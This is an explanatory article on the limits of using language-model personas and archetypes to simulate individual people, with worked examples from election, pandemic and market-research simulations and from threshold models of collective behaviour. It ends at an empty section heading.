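# Limits of archetype-based language model personas in simulating individual people

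## Personas, archetypes and digital twins

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers and companies now use such models in place of human respondents. They describe a person to the model, ask it a survey question or give it a decision to make, and treat the reply as the answer that person would have given. The description, called a *persona*, can be of a real or invented person and can run from a single line to dozens of pages. An *archetype* is one persona that stands for everyone who shares a few attributes, such as age band, sex and income band. A *digital twin* is a persona built from one real person's data to simulate that person.

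Simulated respondents cost little and reply instantly, and their average answers often come close to those of real groups. The open questions are whether an archetype, or even a much more detailed persona, can stand in for a particular person, and whether a good match to a group's answers can hide that the simulated people differ from one another less than real people do.

### How a persona prompt works

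An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) based on the text so far. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the phrase "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. Changing "come" to "eat" reverses the odds. A persona uses the same mechanism on a larger scale, since text about a person, placed before a question, makes some answers more probable and others less. The software then picks randomly among the likely continuations, weighted by their probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different replies.

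In "Out of One, Many: Using Language Models to Simulate Human Samples", GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, completes short first-person self-descriptions. One speaker is a conservative and a strong Republican who is white, male, upper-class and young. The text breaks off just before he lists four words that typically describe supporters of the Democratic Party, and GPT-3 completed it with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". When the speaker was a liberal and a strong Democrat who is white, female, poor and old, GPT-3 described Democrats as "Liberal", "Young", "Female" and "Poor". All of these words except "Young" repeat the persona's own description.

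*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes the standard procedure for studying a population with personas. Researchers prompt a model with a set of personas, treat each reply as one draw from the answers that people of that description would give, and add up the replies. This works only if the replies vary as people's answers do, and they may not. In one of the paper's tests, an instruction-tuned model chose the same option in all 200 calls, although in a single call it could correctly describe the split as 70 to 30.

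### Where the method came from

Sorting people into types and predicting how each type will respond is much older than LLMs. The Simulmatics Corporation, which opened in 1959, did this with the American electorate and advised John F. Kennedy's campaign in 1960. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes how the firm's effort to model the 1962 midterm elections for the New York Times collapsed.

Argyle and colleagues brought the idea to language models and supplied much of its vocabulary. They gave the name *silicon sample* to a set of simulated respondents, one for each participant in a real survey. They gave the name *algorithmic fidelity* to the degree to which the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. Their procedure also corrects for a known flaw in the training text, which over-represents some kinds of people. Write V for a vote and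 B for a backstory, meaning a persona's list of facts. The overall share of each vote is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

By default, a language model generates a skewed mix of backstories, P(B). Argyle and colleagues replaced that mix with the backstories of people in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters. The model then only has to estimate P(V | B), how people with a given backstory vote.

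For three presidential elections, researchers gave GPT-3 up to ten facts about each respondent, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party, and recorded the probability it assigned to a Republican vote. The simulated Republican share was 39.1 percent in 2012, compared with 40.4 percent among the real respondents, and 43.2 percent in 2016, compared with 47.7 percent. In 2020, the only election after the model's training data ended, it was 47.2 percent, compared with 41.2 percent.

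They also compared votes person by person. The simulated vote matched the reported one for 85 to 89 percent of all respondents and 97 percent of strong partisans. Among pure independents, agreement was 59 percent in 2012, 62 percent in 2016 and 53 percent in 2020, the last hardly better than chance. A strong partisan's vote can nearly be predicted from the party named in the prompt, but the persona added little when the listed facts left the answer open.

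Argyle and colleagues wrote that algorithmic fidelity does not imply an ability to simulate a specific individual. In their last experiment, which predicted one survey answer from eleven others, they compared only the overall patterns and did not evaluate whether the predictions matched each individual's answers.

The other founding work, *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), instead tested whether simulated characters behaved believably. The researchers filled a small video-game town, Smallville, with 25 characters that ran on ChatGPT. Each began with a one-paragraph invented biography. John Lin, for instance, runs a pharmacy, loves his family and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The software kept a written record of everything that happened to a character, retrieved the entries relevant to the present moment, periodically drew more general conclusions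 from them, and used the results to plan the character's day. When the researchers gave one character the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party, the invitation spread over two simulated days and five characters arrived at the café on time. Because the characters were invented, the researchers could not check their behaviour against that of real people.

### From archetype to twin

Personas differ mostly in how much information they contain about the person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used an "empty" persona as a comparison, with the same prompt for every respondent and no personal information. This shows how the model answers by default.

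Demographic archetypes describe people by a handful of attributes. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (Chopra, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) simulates the decisions of 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. It uses an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simulated people act and affect one another. The prompt gives a language model a person's gender, age, region and monthly income, along with the number of new cases in the neighbourhood, the months since the pandemic began and any stimulus payment, and asks for a yes or no on whether this person isolates at home. Each unique combination of the characteristics that matter is an archetype, and the researchers query the language model about archetypes instead of individual people. In a hypothetical case where only two genders and six age bands mattered, twelve archetypes would cover the city, with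 an average of 700,000 people each.

A persona that lists more attributes describes a smaller group. The demographics-only persona tested by Peng and colleagues has 14 fields, including education, religion, party, household size and employment. Few people share all 14, so the persona comes close to picking out one person, yet it contains only what a pollster's background questions would collect. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built five personas for each of 1,052 US adults, based on different sources: demographic attributes, a paragraph the person wrote, survey answers, the transcript of a two-hour interview, and the surveys and interview together. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words.

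The most widely used public material for twins comes from Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*. In early 2025, 2,058 US adults answered 500 questions over several sessions that took about two hours and twenty-five minutes in all. The questions break down as follows:

- 14 on demographics
- 279 from personality tests
- 85 on cognitive ability, such as numeracy and logic puzzles
- 34 on economic preferences, such as patience and aversion to risk
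- 48 from classic experiments on errors of judgement
- 40 on whether to buy a product at a given price

The last session repeated 88 of the questions to measure how often people gave the same answer twice. When Peng and colleagues built twins from the whole record, each persona came to about 128,000 characters, all of which went into the prompt. Every twin uses the same underlying model, and only the text before the question changes.

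Some builders also change the model itself by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Dahiya, who works at the simulation company Semilattice, grouped writers of public texts into about 400 clusters and trained a separate add-on to the model for each. The result, which a customer had ordered, simulates small merchants who take card payments in person.

### Who uses simulated people

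Market research is the main commercial use. The consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs worked on a method in which the model replies in free text and software converts each reply to a point on a rating scale, based on its similarity to a set of reference statements. They tested the method on 57 surveys about personal-care product ideas, with 9,300 human responses. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that the method's ranking of the products by intent to buy reached about 90 percent of the reliability that people show when they answer twice.

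In December 2025 the simulation company Aaru raised money at a valuation of up to $1 billion, according to Daily Research News Online's *Further Funding for Consumer Simulation Platform Aaru* (2025). Its product replaces parts of surveys and research experiments with simulated consumers. Joon Sung Park, Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang, three of the researchers behind Smallville, founded a competitor, Simile. It raised $100 million in February 2026 and another $200 million in July, at a valuation of $2 billion, according to Dina's *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (2026). In autumn 2025 the pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine.

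Other clients test software on simulated users before releasing it, or rehearse earnings calls, on which executives of listed companies take questions from analysts (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Park says the system forecast eight of ten analyst questions on a simulated call. Simile says its customers also model the outcomes of lawsuits and the effects of policy changes.

A company ranking 57 product ideas needs a good average for each idea, but a company trying to predict which patients will stop taking a medicine needs to tell individual patients apart. Simile puts its accuracy at 85 to 99 percent, which is hard to interpret without knowing whether the figure refers to averages or to differences between individuals.

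### Three levels of fidelity

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, split each answer into a part that belongs to the question and a part that belongs to the person. An *item* is one question or measured outcome, and the *item mean* is the average human answer to it. A person's *deviation* is their answer minus the item mean, so each answer is the sum of the item mean and the deviation.

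A simulation can succeed at three levels. *Item-mean fidelity* requires the average simulated answer to each item to match the human average. *Distributional fidelity* also requires the simulated answers to have the same spread and shape as the human ones. *Individual fidelity* further requires each simulated person's deviation from the average to match that of the corresponding real person. A simulation that reaches only the first or second level has *group-level fidelity*, whether for a population or a subgroup.

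Suppose four people rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to buy a new toothpaste. A perfect simulation would return their answers exactly. The table also shows two imperfect simulations. The flat simulation predicts the mean answer for everyone. The shuffled simulation takes the perfect predictions and moves each one down a row, with the last going to the top.

| Person | Real answer | Deviation | Flat simulation | Shuffled simulation |
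|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | −3 | 5 | 8 |
| Ben | 4 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| Chris | 6 | +1 | 5 | 4 |
| Ellen | 8 | +3 | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Average size of error | | | 2 | 3 |

The shuffled column contains the same values as the real one (2, 4, 6 and 8), so its average and spread are correct, but it gives every person the wrong value. A manager using it would correctly count two of the four as leaning towards buying. But if the manager had one free sample for the keenest customer, it would go to Anna, who likes the toothpaste least.

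The flat simulation matches the group average but gives every person the same answer, so a good match on averages can hide a loss of variety. It also has the smaller average error, 2 points against 3. Measures like this favor cautious predictions, and Ahn and colleagues point out that a simulation can score well on them by making the same prediction for every participant.

They also ran the shuffle on real data, using the digital twins from the study by Peng and colleagues. When each prediction was matched to its own person, the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations was 4.44 percent. They then reassigned each participant's predictions to another participant in the same study 10,000 times, which kept the averages and spreads the same. The squared correlation never exceeded 0.036 percent. The model had therefore captured some information about each person, though 4.44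 percent is low.

An archetype, by design, cannot distinguish between members of its group. Two women in the same age and income band get the same prompt, and so the same odds of isolating at home. Chopra and colleagues draw each simulated person's decision at random from those odds. This keeps members of a group from all acting alike, but chance determines which of the two women isolates. An archetype can match its group's average and spread, but only a persona that includes more than the group's shared attributes could distinguish the individuals.

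Few studies have checked whether richer personas predict individuals better than a flat simulation does. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated answers. By their criteria, 35 papers tested only item means, 11 tested distributions, and six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. None of those six compared its simulation with a flat one.

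## How one archetype decides for thousands of simulated people

An agent-based model of a whole city needs a decision from every simulated person at every step. A model of New York needs 8.4 million answers a week on whether to isolate at home, and millions more on whether to go to work. Putting each question to a language model separately costs too much, so simulations that did this stayed small, with 25 characters in Smallville, 100 people in one epidemic model and 300 in a model of an economy. Larger simulations used hand-written rules. Chopra and colleagues devised archetypes so that they could use a language model to simulate a whole city. They presented the method in 2025 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, and built it into AgentTorch, their open-source simulation software.

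### From one question to 8.4 million decisions

The method has four steps.

1. The researchers pick the attributes that they expect to affect a decision and list every combination of their values, which gives them the archetypes.
2. They put the question to the language model M times for each archetype. The prompt demands a "Yes" or "No" and one sentence of explanation, and it rules out replies such as "It is unclear".
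3. They count each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and take the average as the archetype's probability of saying yes.
4. For every simulated person, the software makes a random draw with the probability of that person's archetype.

Written as a formula, with ξ for a single reply, step 3 is

p = (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_M) / M.

Suppose 60,000 simulated women share an age band, an income band and a borough, and the model's three replies on whether they isolate are yes, yes and no. Each woman then has a 2/3 probability of isolating. The software draws separately for each of them, and about 40,000 isolate. The next week the simulation has new case numbers, so the researchers query the model again and the software draws again.

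The case numbers in the prompt come from the simulation itself, not from New York's records. A forecast has no records to use, and an unadjusted simulation may peak in different weeks from the real cases. The language model therefore has to answer while the simulation runs, which makes the number of queries matter even more.

Each step takes K × A × M queries, where K is the number of archetypes, A the number of decisions and M the number of repeats. Twelve archetypes, two decisions and three repeats therefore take 72 queries, whatever the size of the population. In the New York study, about 400 queries supplied one weekly decision for all 8.4 million people, or one query for every 21,000 people. *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025) puts the cost of simulating their behaviour over 90 steps at $500.

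Chopra justifies the shortcut by arguing that people's circumstances vary enormously while their ways of deciding often follow similar patterns. Grouping also suits the available data, because census tables usually count people by age band rather than by exact age, so a simulated 31-year-old and a simulated 34-year-old look the same before any grouping starts. Archetypes can include things that change, such as illness or employment, so a person who loses a job can move to a different archetype.

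Because the simulation redraws each person's decision every week, simulated people have no lasting habits beyond those of their archetype. If an archetype's probability of isolating stays at 1/3 for four weeks, about 20 percent of its members never isolate, about 1 percent isolate every week, and the rest isolate in some weeks, chosen at random. A real group with the same weekly total might consist of one third who always stay home and two thirds who never do.

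### What three replies can express

Chopra and colleagues set M to 3 in the New York study, so each archetype's probability is the average of three yes-or-no replies. That average can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, whatever the model's own odds of answering yes. The table shows how often each value comes up for three different odds.

| Model's own odds of a yes | Estimate 0 | Estimate 1/3 | Estimate 2/3 | Estimate 1 |
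|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 2.7% | 18.9% | 44.1% | 34.3% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 24.3% | 72.9% |

Chopra and colleagues write that their method avoids a "degenerate solution" in which everyone in a group decides alike, because each member gets a separate draw. This works only if the replies disagree. When all three are yes, the probability is 1 and every member does the same thing. If the model answers yes to a question nine times in ten, all three replies will be yes about 73 percent of the time. With a single query per archetype, a setting the researchers also tried, every member always does the same thing. If a model gives the same reply in all 200 calls, as one did in the test described earlier, no practical value of M would help.

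Estimating an archetype's probability from three replies causes larger errors for a single group than for the whole city. If the model's true probability is 50 percent, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. Everyone in the archetype shares the same error, so a larger group does not reduce it. Across 100 archetypes of equal size, the errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the city's total is about 3 points.

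The researchers tested 1, 3 and 6 queries per archetype (M) with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which later models have since replaced. GPT-4o matched the employment data better with few queries, but GPT-3.5 improved significantly with more. The researchers suggest that averaging reduces the effect of biased replies and captures realistic variability. More queries bring the estimate closer to the model's own probability of giving each answer. But if a model says yes 90 percent of the time for a group in which 60 percent of people would, the average of a thousand queries will still be close to 90 percent.

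Another way to avoid the limit of four values is to ask the model for the probability directly. AgentTorch's *Guide to Prompting LLM as ABM Agents*, a tutorial for the released software, uses a prompt for a single number between 0 and 1. The probability then depends on how well the model can estimate a rate rather than on the mix of replies it happens to give.

### The New York tests

The simulated city is built on the 2022 American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey, and its people meet through household, workplace and mobility networks. Chopra and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to run two kinds of test on it.

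One test compared simulated willingness to work against US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on labour force participation for December 2020 to March 2021. The first prompt gave only demographic attributes, the second added the state of the epidemic, and the third also mentioned stimulus payments. The match improved with each addition. Simulated and official figures rose and fell together in three of the five boroughs, which have about 5 million inhabitants. A second run for March to May 2022, when payments had shrunk and people were tired of restrictions, also found positive correlations.

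Correlation is a lenient measure here because it depends on whether two series move together, regardless of their levels. A simulation in which participation rises by one point can correlate perfectly with a city where it rises by ten. The window was also only four months long. In two boroughs, the method did not produce the positive match, although the prompts followed the same template.

The other test was a forecast. The model of disease gives each person a weekly chance of infection that grows with the share of infected contacts:

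chance of infection = 1 − exp(−β × S × infected contacts / all contacts).

S is the person's susceptibility, and β is a number that sets how easily the virus spreads. The formula doesn't count infected contacts who isolate. A second formula calculates the unemployment rate from people's willingness to work and past unemployment claims, using two more adjustable numbers. The researchers fitted all three numbers to New York's recorded infections and unemployment, then forecast infections for 16 weeks and employment for 80 weeks.

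They compared three kinds of simulated people, allowing at most 300 queries per step:

| Simulated people | How they decide | Error on unemployment | Error on infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 million | Archetypes | 24.59 | 95.17 |
| 8.4 million | Hand-written rules | 41.05 | 2,914.73 |
| 300, scaled up to the city | One query per person | 56.98 | 4,311.70 |

The archetypes had the smallest error on both outcomes and needed 95 percent less computing time than the version with one query per person. The figures are mean squared errors, which exaggerate the differences. Their square roots are 5.0, 6.4 and 7.5 for unemployment, and 10, 54 and 66 for infections. By this measure, the archetypes' error on infections was less than a fifth that of the hand-written rules, but their advantage on unemployment was modest.

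### Reading the comparison

The table cannot show that asking about a type of person works better than asking about each person, because the two versions also differed in population size. The version with one query per person had 300 inhabitants, each standing for 28,000 New Yorkers. An epidemic in a town of 300 depends heavily on chance. If one person in 200 is infected, the town has one or two cases, and a single recovery can end the outbreak. Scaling the result up to the city multiplies any chance variation in the number of cases by 28,000.

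Chopra and colleagues chose this design because they were asking how best to use a fixed number of queries, and they concluded that scale matters. The hand-written rules support this conclusion, since they used no language model and still did better than the 300 individually prompted people. The researchers also state that individual queries can suit small populations with highly personalised interventions. There is no comparison at equal size, such as a town of 10,000 simulated once with archetypes and once with a query for each inhabitant.

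Individual prompts added little information about each person. In the first version of the paper, from September 2024, Chopra and colleagues write that archetype prompts used attributes at the resolution of the census, while individual prompts used each person's own attributes. But the simulated New Yorkers are random combinations of census attributes, so neither kind of prompt contained anything a real person had said or done.

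The hand-written rules were also a weak baseline for infections. They used the infection formula unmodified, which has no term for people staying home when cases rise. The archetypes did account for this, because their prompt included the case count. Including a simple rule such as "isolate more when cases go up" would have tested whether the language model added anything beyond that reaction.

Fitting the model to city-wide records can also hide errors in simulated behaviour. The epidemic's growth depends roughly on β multiplied by the share of infected people who do not isolate. This product is 2 if half of them isolate and β is 4, or if a fifth isolate and β is 2.5, so the two epidemics look alike. Fitting can therefore compensate for archetypes that isolate far too often, as long as they do so consistently, but not for archetypes that isolate at the wrong times. Since the researchers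 scored the forecasts on data that they had not used for fitting, the low error on infections is fair evidence that simulated behaviour shifted in about the right way at about the right time. It is only weak evidence of how many people stayed home, and no evidence of which people did.

No test compared a simulated person's decision with a real person's. The researchers list this as a limitation, saying that the accuracy of individual behaviour is hard to verify and asking for new methods and benchmarks. They list three others: language models can give inconsistent or biased answers, the simulated decisions are simple, and archetypes "may not always capture the desired heterogeneity of individual agents", so better methods are needed for choosing them. Elsewhere they say that real behaviour can be much more complex than a prompt can express, and that the model's training text may already contain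 the events it is supposed to simulate.

Some of the paper's proposed uses go beyond these tests. After fitting the model to whole boroughs, the paper maps the effect of stimulus payments on employment by zip code. It also simulates the Delta variant of the virus arriving 30 weeks later, by adding 30 weeks to the pandemic's length in the prompt. The simulated people become less willing to isolate, and the outbreak grows. This shows that the model reacts to a line about elapsed time, but there is no record of a late Delta wave to compare the result with.

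The software is nonetheless being used in government work. According to MIT Media Lab's post about the study, *new paper on limits of agency at aamas 2025*, the researchers and New Zealand's Environmental Science and Research institute are using AgentTorch to simulate the country's 5 million citizens and help prepare for H5N1 bird flu. The post does not specify whether this simulation uses archetypes, and AgentTorch can also run without language models.

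### Households that decide separately

In *Large Population Models*, Chopra generalizes the method. The model can choose among several options instead of only yes and no, and the number of archetypes can change as the simulation runs. Chopra claims the method preserves variety within groups as well as between them. The next section examines whether random draws restore the variety of a human group.

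Chopra also names a flaw in the draws. The software makes each one independently, but during the pandemic households often decided together about isolating, vaccination and spending a stimulus payment. If each partner in a couple has a 50 percent chance of isolating, independent draws put both at home in a quarter of couples, one in half and neither in a quarter. If real couples always agree, both isolate in half of the households and neither does in the other half. The number of people at home is the same, but the simulation contains many homes where one partner isolates and the other goes out, and the real city has none. Chopra writes that independent draws lead to unrealistic results, particularly for policies aimed at households, and he lists archetypes for whole groups as an open problem.

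### A bank of stored decisions

Khaokaew, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making*, moved all the queries to before the simulation starts. They simulated an influenza-like illness in the downtown areas of Atlanta and San Francisco and asked whether people with symptoms would report them to the health authorities. Their archetypes combine five attributes:

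- age, under or over 50
- race, in four categories
- gender, male or female
- education, in three levels
- household income, above or below $70,000

That makes 96 combinations. Each has a five-digit key, and the researchers queried the model at least five times per key and stored the count of each reply. When a simulated person falls ill, the software looks up the matching key and picks one of the stored replies at random. If a key has four yes replies and one no, for example, the person has an 80 percent chance of reporting. For the main results, the researchers pooled the replies of four small open models. This gives at least 20 replies per key, so the probabilities can vary in much smaller steps than the thirds used in the New York study.

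A sixth digit can represent a circumstance, such as a relative having already reported an illness, and direct the person to a different set of stored replies. But the researchers have to foresee each circumstance and query the model about it in advance. They note that the bank cannot adapt continuously as an epidemic unfolds. The New York method does this by putting fresh case numbers into each prompt. However, with the bank, the simulation takes little computation to repeat, and anyone can inspect the model's replies for each group.

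Their earlier simulation used a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, fitted to individuals' survey answers. Its reporting probabilities ranged from 0.38 to 0.96 across demographic groups, while those from the language models ranged from 0.04 to 1.00. Khaokaew and colleagues present the wider range as a gain in behavioural diversity, but it reflects diversity between groups and is an improvement only if real groups differ that much. The two methods' rankings of which groups report more were moderately similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.41 in both cities, where 1 would mean the same order.

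An outside check compared the simulation with a survey on Americans' intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. In both, rates rose with income and education, but the levels differed widely. Among people with high incomes, 81 percent of survey respondents intended to get vaccinated, while 96 percent of simulated people reported symptoms. Among those with low incomes, the figures were 54 and 74 percent. Because vaccination and symptom reporting are different behaviours, the comparison can support the order of the groups but not the size of the rates.

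The rates also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. A plain question about reporting symptoms gave rates near 90 percent. Changes to the context, such as mentioning quarantine or a relative's decision, moved the city-wide rate by 25 to 35 percent. The income and education groups ranked in the same order under all five prompts. A health department could use such a bank to guess which neighbourhoods will under-report, but not to estimate how many cases it is missing.

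### Other ways to ask less

Several projects try to simulate many people with few language model queries. OpenCity, a city simulator, processes people with similar profiles in batches, according to the survey *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025). In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) fits a simple formula to between a few hundred and a few thousand of the language model's decisions, then runs the simulation on a laptop with the formula in place of the model. He tested this on his own reconstruction of an economic simulation and on seven others, and concluded that its success depends mainly on what each simulated person perceives. Both methods aim to reproduce the behaviour of the large simulation, so they also reproduce whatever the language model gets wrong about people.

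Decision models are a newer kind of AI model that removes the need to repeat the question. They take a situation and a list of options and return a probability for each option in a single pass, without writing text. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten of them with eight language models. The leading decision models ran about ten times as fast as the fastest language model and could cost less than a hundredth as much. At that price, a simulation could use many more archetypes.

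In one test, the researchers took 1,000 US households from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey and gave each model a persona for each household with eight attributes, including age, state, education and income bracket. The question, which had seven possible answers, was how the household would change its spending if its future earnings rose or fell by 10 percent. All but two of the language models were further from the human distribution of answers than a guess that gave each option an equal share. The four leading decision models were closer to the human distribution than every language model.

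Chopra and colleagues expected their results to improve as language models matured, but newer models have not reliably improved the spread of answers, at least on this survey. Saxena and colleagues compared only the overall distributions, so the better fit of the decision models does not show that any persona answered like its own household.

They also repeated a field experiment in which real applicants to a call centre chose between a standard job and a more flexible one at different wages. As the wage gap changed, the choices of the applicants and the leading decision models shifted gradually, while the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other. In a simulation built on archetypes, such a switch would move everyone with the same archetype at once.

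## What grouping people removes, and when it changes the total

Suppose half the people in a group would isolate, and the model correctly gives their archetype a 0.5 probability of isolating. The simulation still omits differences between members that the archetype doesn't capture. Some simulated totals are right anyway, but others are badly wrong.

### Spread between groups and within them

Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. When people fall into groups, the variance splits exactly into two parts:

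total variance = Σ w × (m − M)² + Σ w × v

Both sums run over the groups. M is the overall mean, w is a group's share of the people, m is the group's mean and v is its variance. The first sum is the variance between groups and the second is the variance within them.

The four toothpaste customers from the earlier example gave ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8, with a mean and variance of 5. Suppose Anna and Ben are under 40, and Chris and Ellen are over 40. The age groups have means of 3 and 7, so the variance is 4 between groups and 1 within them. A simulation that gives everyone their age group's mean keeps 80 percent of the variance. If the researchers group by sex instead, Anna and Ellen average 5, and so do Ben and Chris. The simulation then loses all the variance, because all of it is within the groups. An archetype can only keep differences that are associated with the attributes that define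 it.

For a yes-or-no decision, a group in which a share p says yes has a variance of p(1 − p). Random draws with probability p reproduce it, so Chopra is right, for any single week, that they preserve variety within groups. But the variance within a group has two sources. If each person has a lasting probability q of saying yes, then

p(1 − p) = variance of q across people + average of q(1 − q).

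The variance of q measures lasting differences between people, and the average of q(1 − q) measures how much each person's decisions change from week to week. Everyone in an archetype has the same q, so there are no lasting differences and all the variance comes from week-to-week chance.

### The same weekly average from different people

The loss of lasting habits matters more over a longer period. Take 100 people, of whom half isolate every week for ten weeks and half never do, and compare them with an archetype that has a probability of 0.5:

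| Over ten weeks | Real group | Archetype |
|---|---|---|
| Average number at home each week | 50 | 50 |
| Average weeks isolated per person | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of weeks isolated | 5 | 1.58 |
| People who never isolate | 50 | about 0.1 |
| People who isolate every week | 50 | about 0.1 |

Over T weeks, the variance in the number of weeks isolated is T² × (variance of q) + T × (average of q(1 − q)). Over 10 weeks, this is 100 × 0.25 + 0 = 25 in the real group and 0 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 in the archetype. Variance from lasting differences between people grows with T², while variance from week-to-week chance grows only with T. The probability that a simulated person never isolates is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

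Grouping people this way can change whether a simulated epidemic grows. Suppose that people who isolate neither catch the virus nor pass it on, that each case is infectious for one week, and that a case would infect four others if nobody isolated. In the real group, half the people always isolate and half never do. Everyone who catches the virus therefore goes out while infectious and infects two people, because half the others are at home, so cases double every week. In the archetype, each person has a 50% chance of isolating in any given week, so half of the infected people stay at home during their infectious week. The average case infects only one person, and the outbreak doesn't grow.

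Fitting the model to recorded cases, as in the New York study, hides the problem only at first. If researchers double β, the simulated outbreak starts at the right speed but lasts too long. In a large population of this kind, the real outbreak ends after infecting about 40 percent of people, because half the population is never exposed. The refitted simulation infects about 75 percent, because almost everyone in it eventually goes out. Real people are less extreme than the two halves in this example, so the error would usually be smaller.

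To fix this, the software can draw one value of q for each simulated person at the start and use it for every weekly draw. In the example, half the people would get 1 and half would get 0, and the simulation would match every row of the table. The software would still assign these values at random, so it would have the right number of people who never isolate but wouldn't show which real people they are.

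To do this, researchers need to know how much q varies. They can measure this by surveying the same people in two different weeks, as long as those people's tendencies are stable. The correlation between the two answers equals the variance of q divided by p(1 − p), which is 1 in the real group and 0 in the archetype. A survey from a single week is not enough, because 50 people are at home in both versions. Querying the language model more often does not help either, because each reply to an archetype's prompt is a separate draw.

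Prompting each person separately may not produce steady habits either. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that a language model has no continuous memory and responds only to the text it is given. Small changes in that text can make a simulated person act inconsistently, and researchers may then mistake this inconsistency for a real social change.

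Redrawing every week also assumes that one person varies over time as much as the group varies at one moment. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) tested this kind of assumption on six samples, each with 87 to 94 participants and as many measurements per participant as there were participants. Group and individual averages agreed to some extent, but the variance was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. In the isolation example, each person varies less over time than the group varies at one moment, so the error can go in either direction.

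Relationships between variables can also differ from person to person. According to *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, Fisher and colleagues found only positive correlations between fear and avoidance when they compared people with one another. When they followed individuals over time, one subgroup showed no correlation, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. An archetype that isolates more as cases rise gives every member the same reaction, even if the group's average combines strong, weak and opposite reactions.

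### When the differences cancel

If each person adds to a total separately, the differences within a group cancel. The number of people at home in week six depends only on the average probability, so an archetype gets it right. A pharmacy could use one to decide how many doses of a medicine to stock each week. But an archetype with the numbers above would put the number of patients who never take the medicine at 0.1 instead of 50.

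Differences between people also matter when they react to one another. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before that person does. In a crowd of 100, one person has threshold 0, one has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

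If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. He warns against inferring what individuals are like from what a group does.

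In general, if a share r of the crowd is rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is F(r), the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation rises towards about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six. Just past that point, it jumps to nearly 100.

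Suppose the thresholds in a real crowd have an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 15, which is enough for everybody to riot. A simulation with the same average but a standard deviation of 12, a fifth less, ends with about four rioters. If an archetype gives everyone the average threshold of 25, nobody riots.

Even the exact distribution for a city may not determine what one crowd does. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 people drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. About 37 percent of these crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, so nobody riots. Another 14 percent have exactly one such person and nobody with threshold 1, so only one person riots. Just over half of the crowds stay almost completely calm, although the thresholds in the population as a whole would allow a full riot. A single real event is therefore weak evidence for or against a simulation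 of this kind.

Granovetter's people follow their thresholds without error, which real people don't. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the strict rule with a probability of joining:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(0.2 × (T − L))),

where T is the person's threshold and L is the percentage of the group already taking part. On average, people then depart from their thresholds about 3 percent of the time. The researchers drew 100 groups of 100 people at Granovetter's critical point, with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. With strict thresholds, only 25 percent of the groups reached nearly full participation. With the small amount of randomness, all of them did, within 25 steps, because someone occasionally acted early and filled a gap in the chain.

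The randomness led everyone in groups of 1,000 to join within ten steps, but groups of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as before. The exact thresholds of a few people may therefore matter much less in a city of millions than Granovetter's first example suggests.

This is a good argument for random draws, but it doesn't justify using archetypes. Macy and Evtushenko added randomness to people who already had different thresholds. If all 100 people have a threshold of 25 and the same randomness, each has a 0.7 percent chance of joining when nobody else has. On average, fewer than one person takes part at any time, and the riot never starts. A simulation of a large group doesn't need to reproduce individual differences exactly, but it still needs about the right amount of variation between people.

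### Why smaller groups are no easy cure

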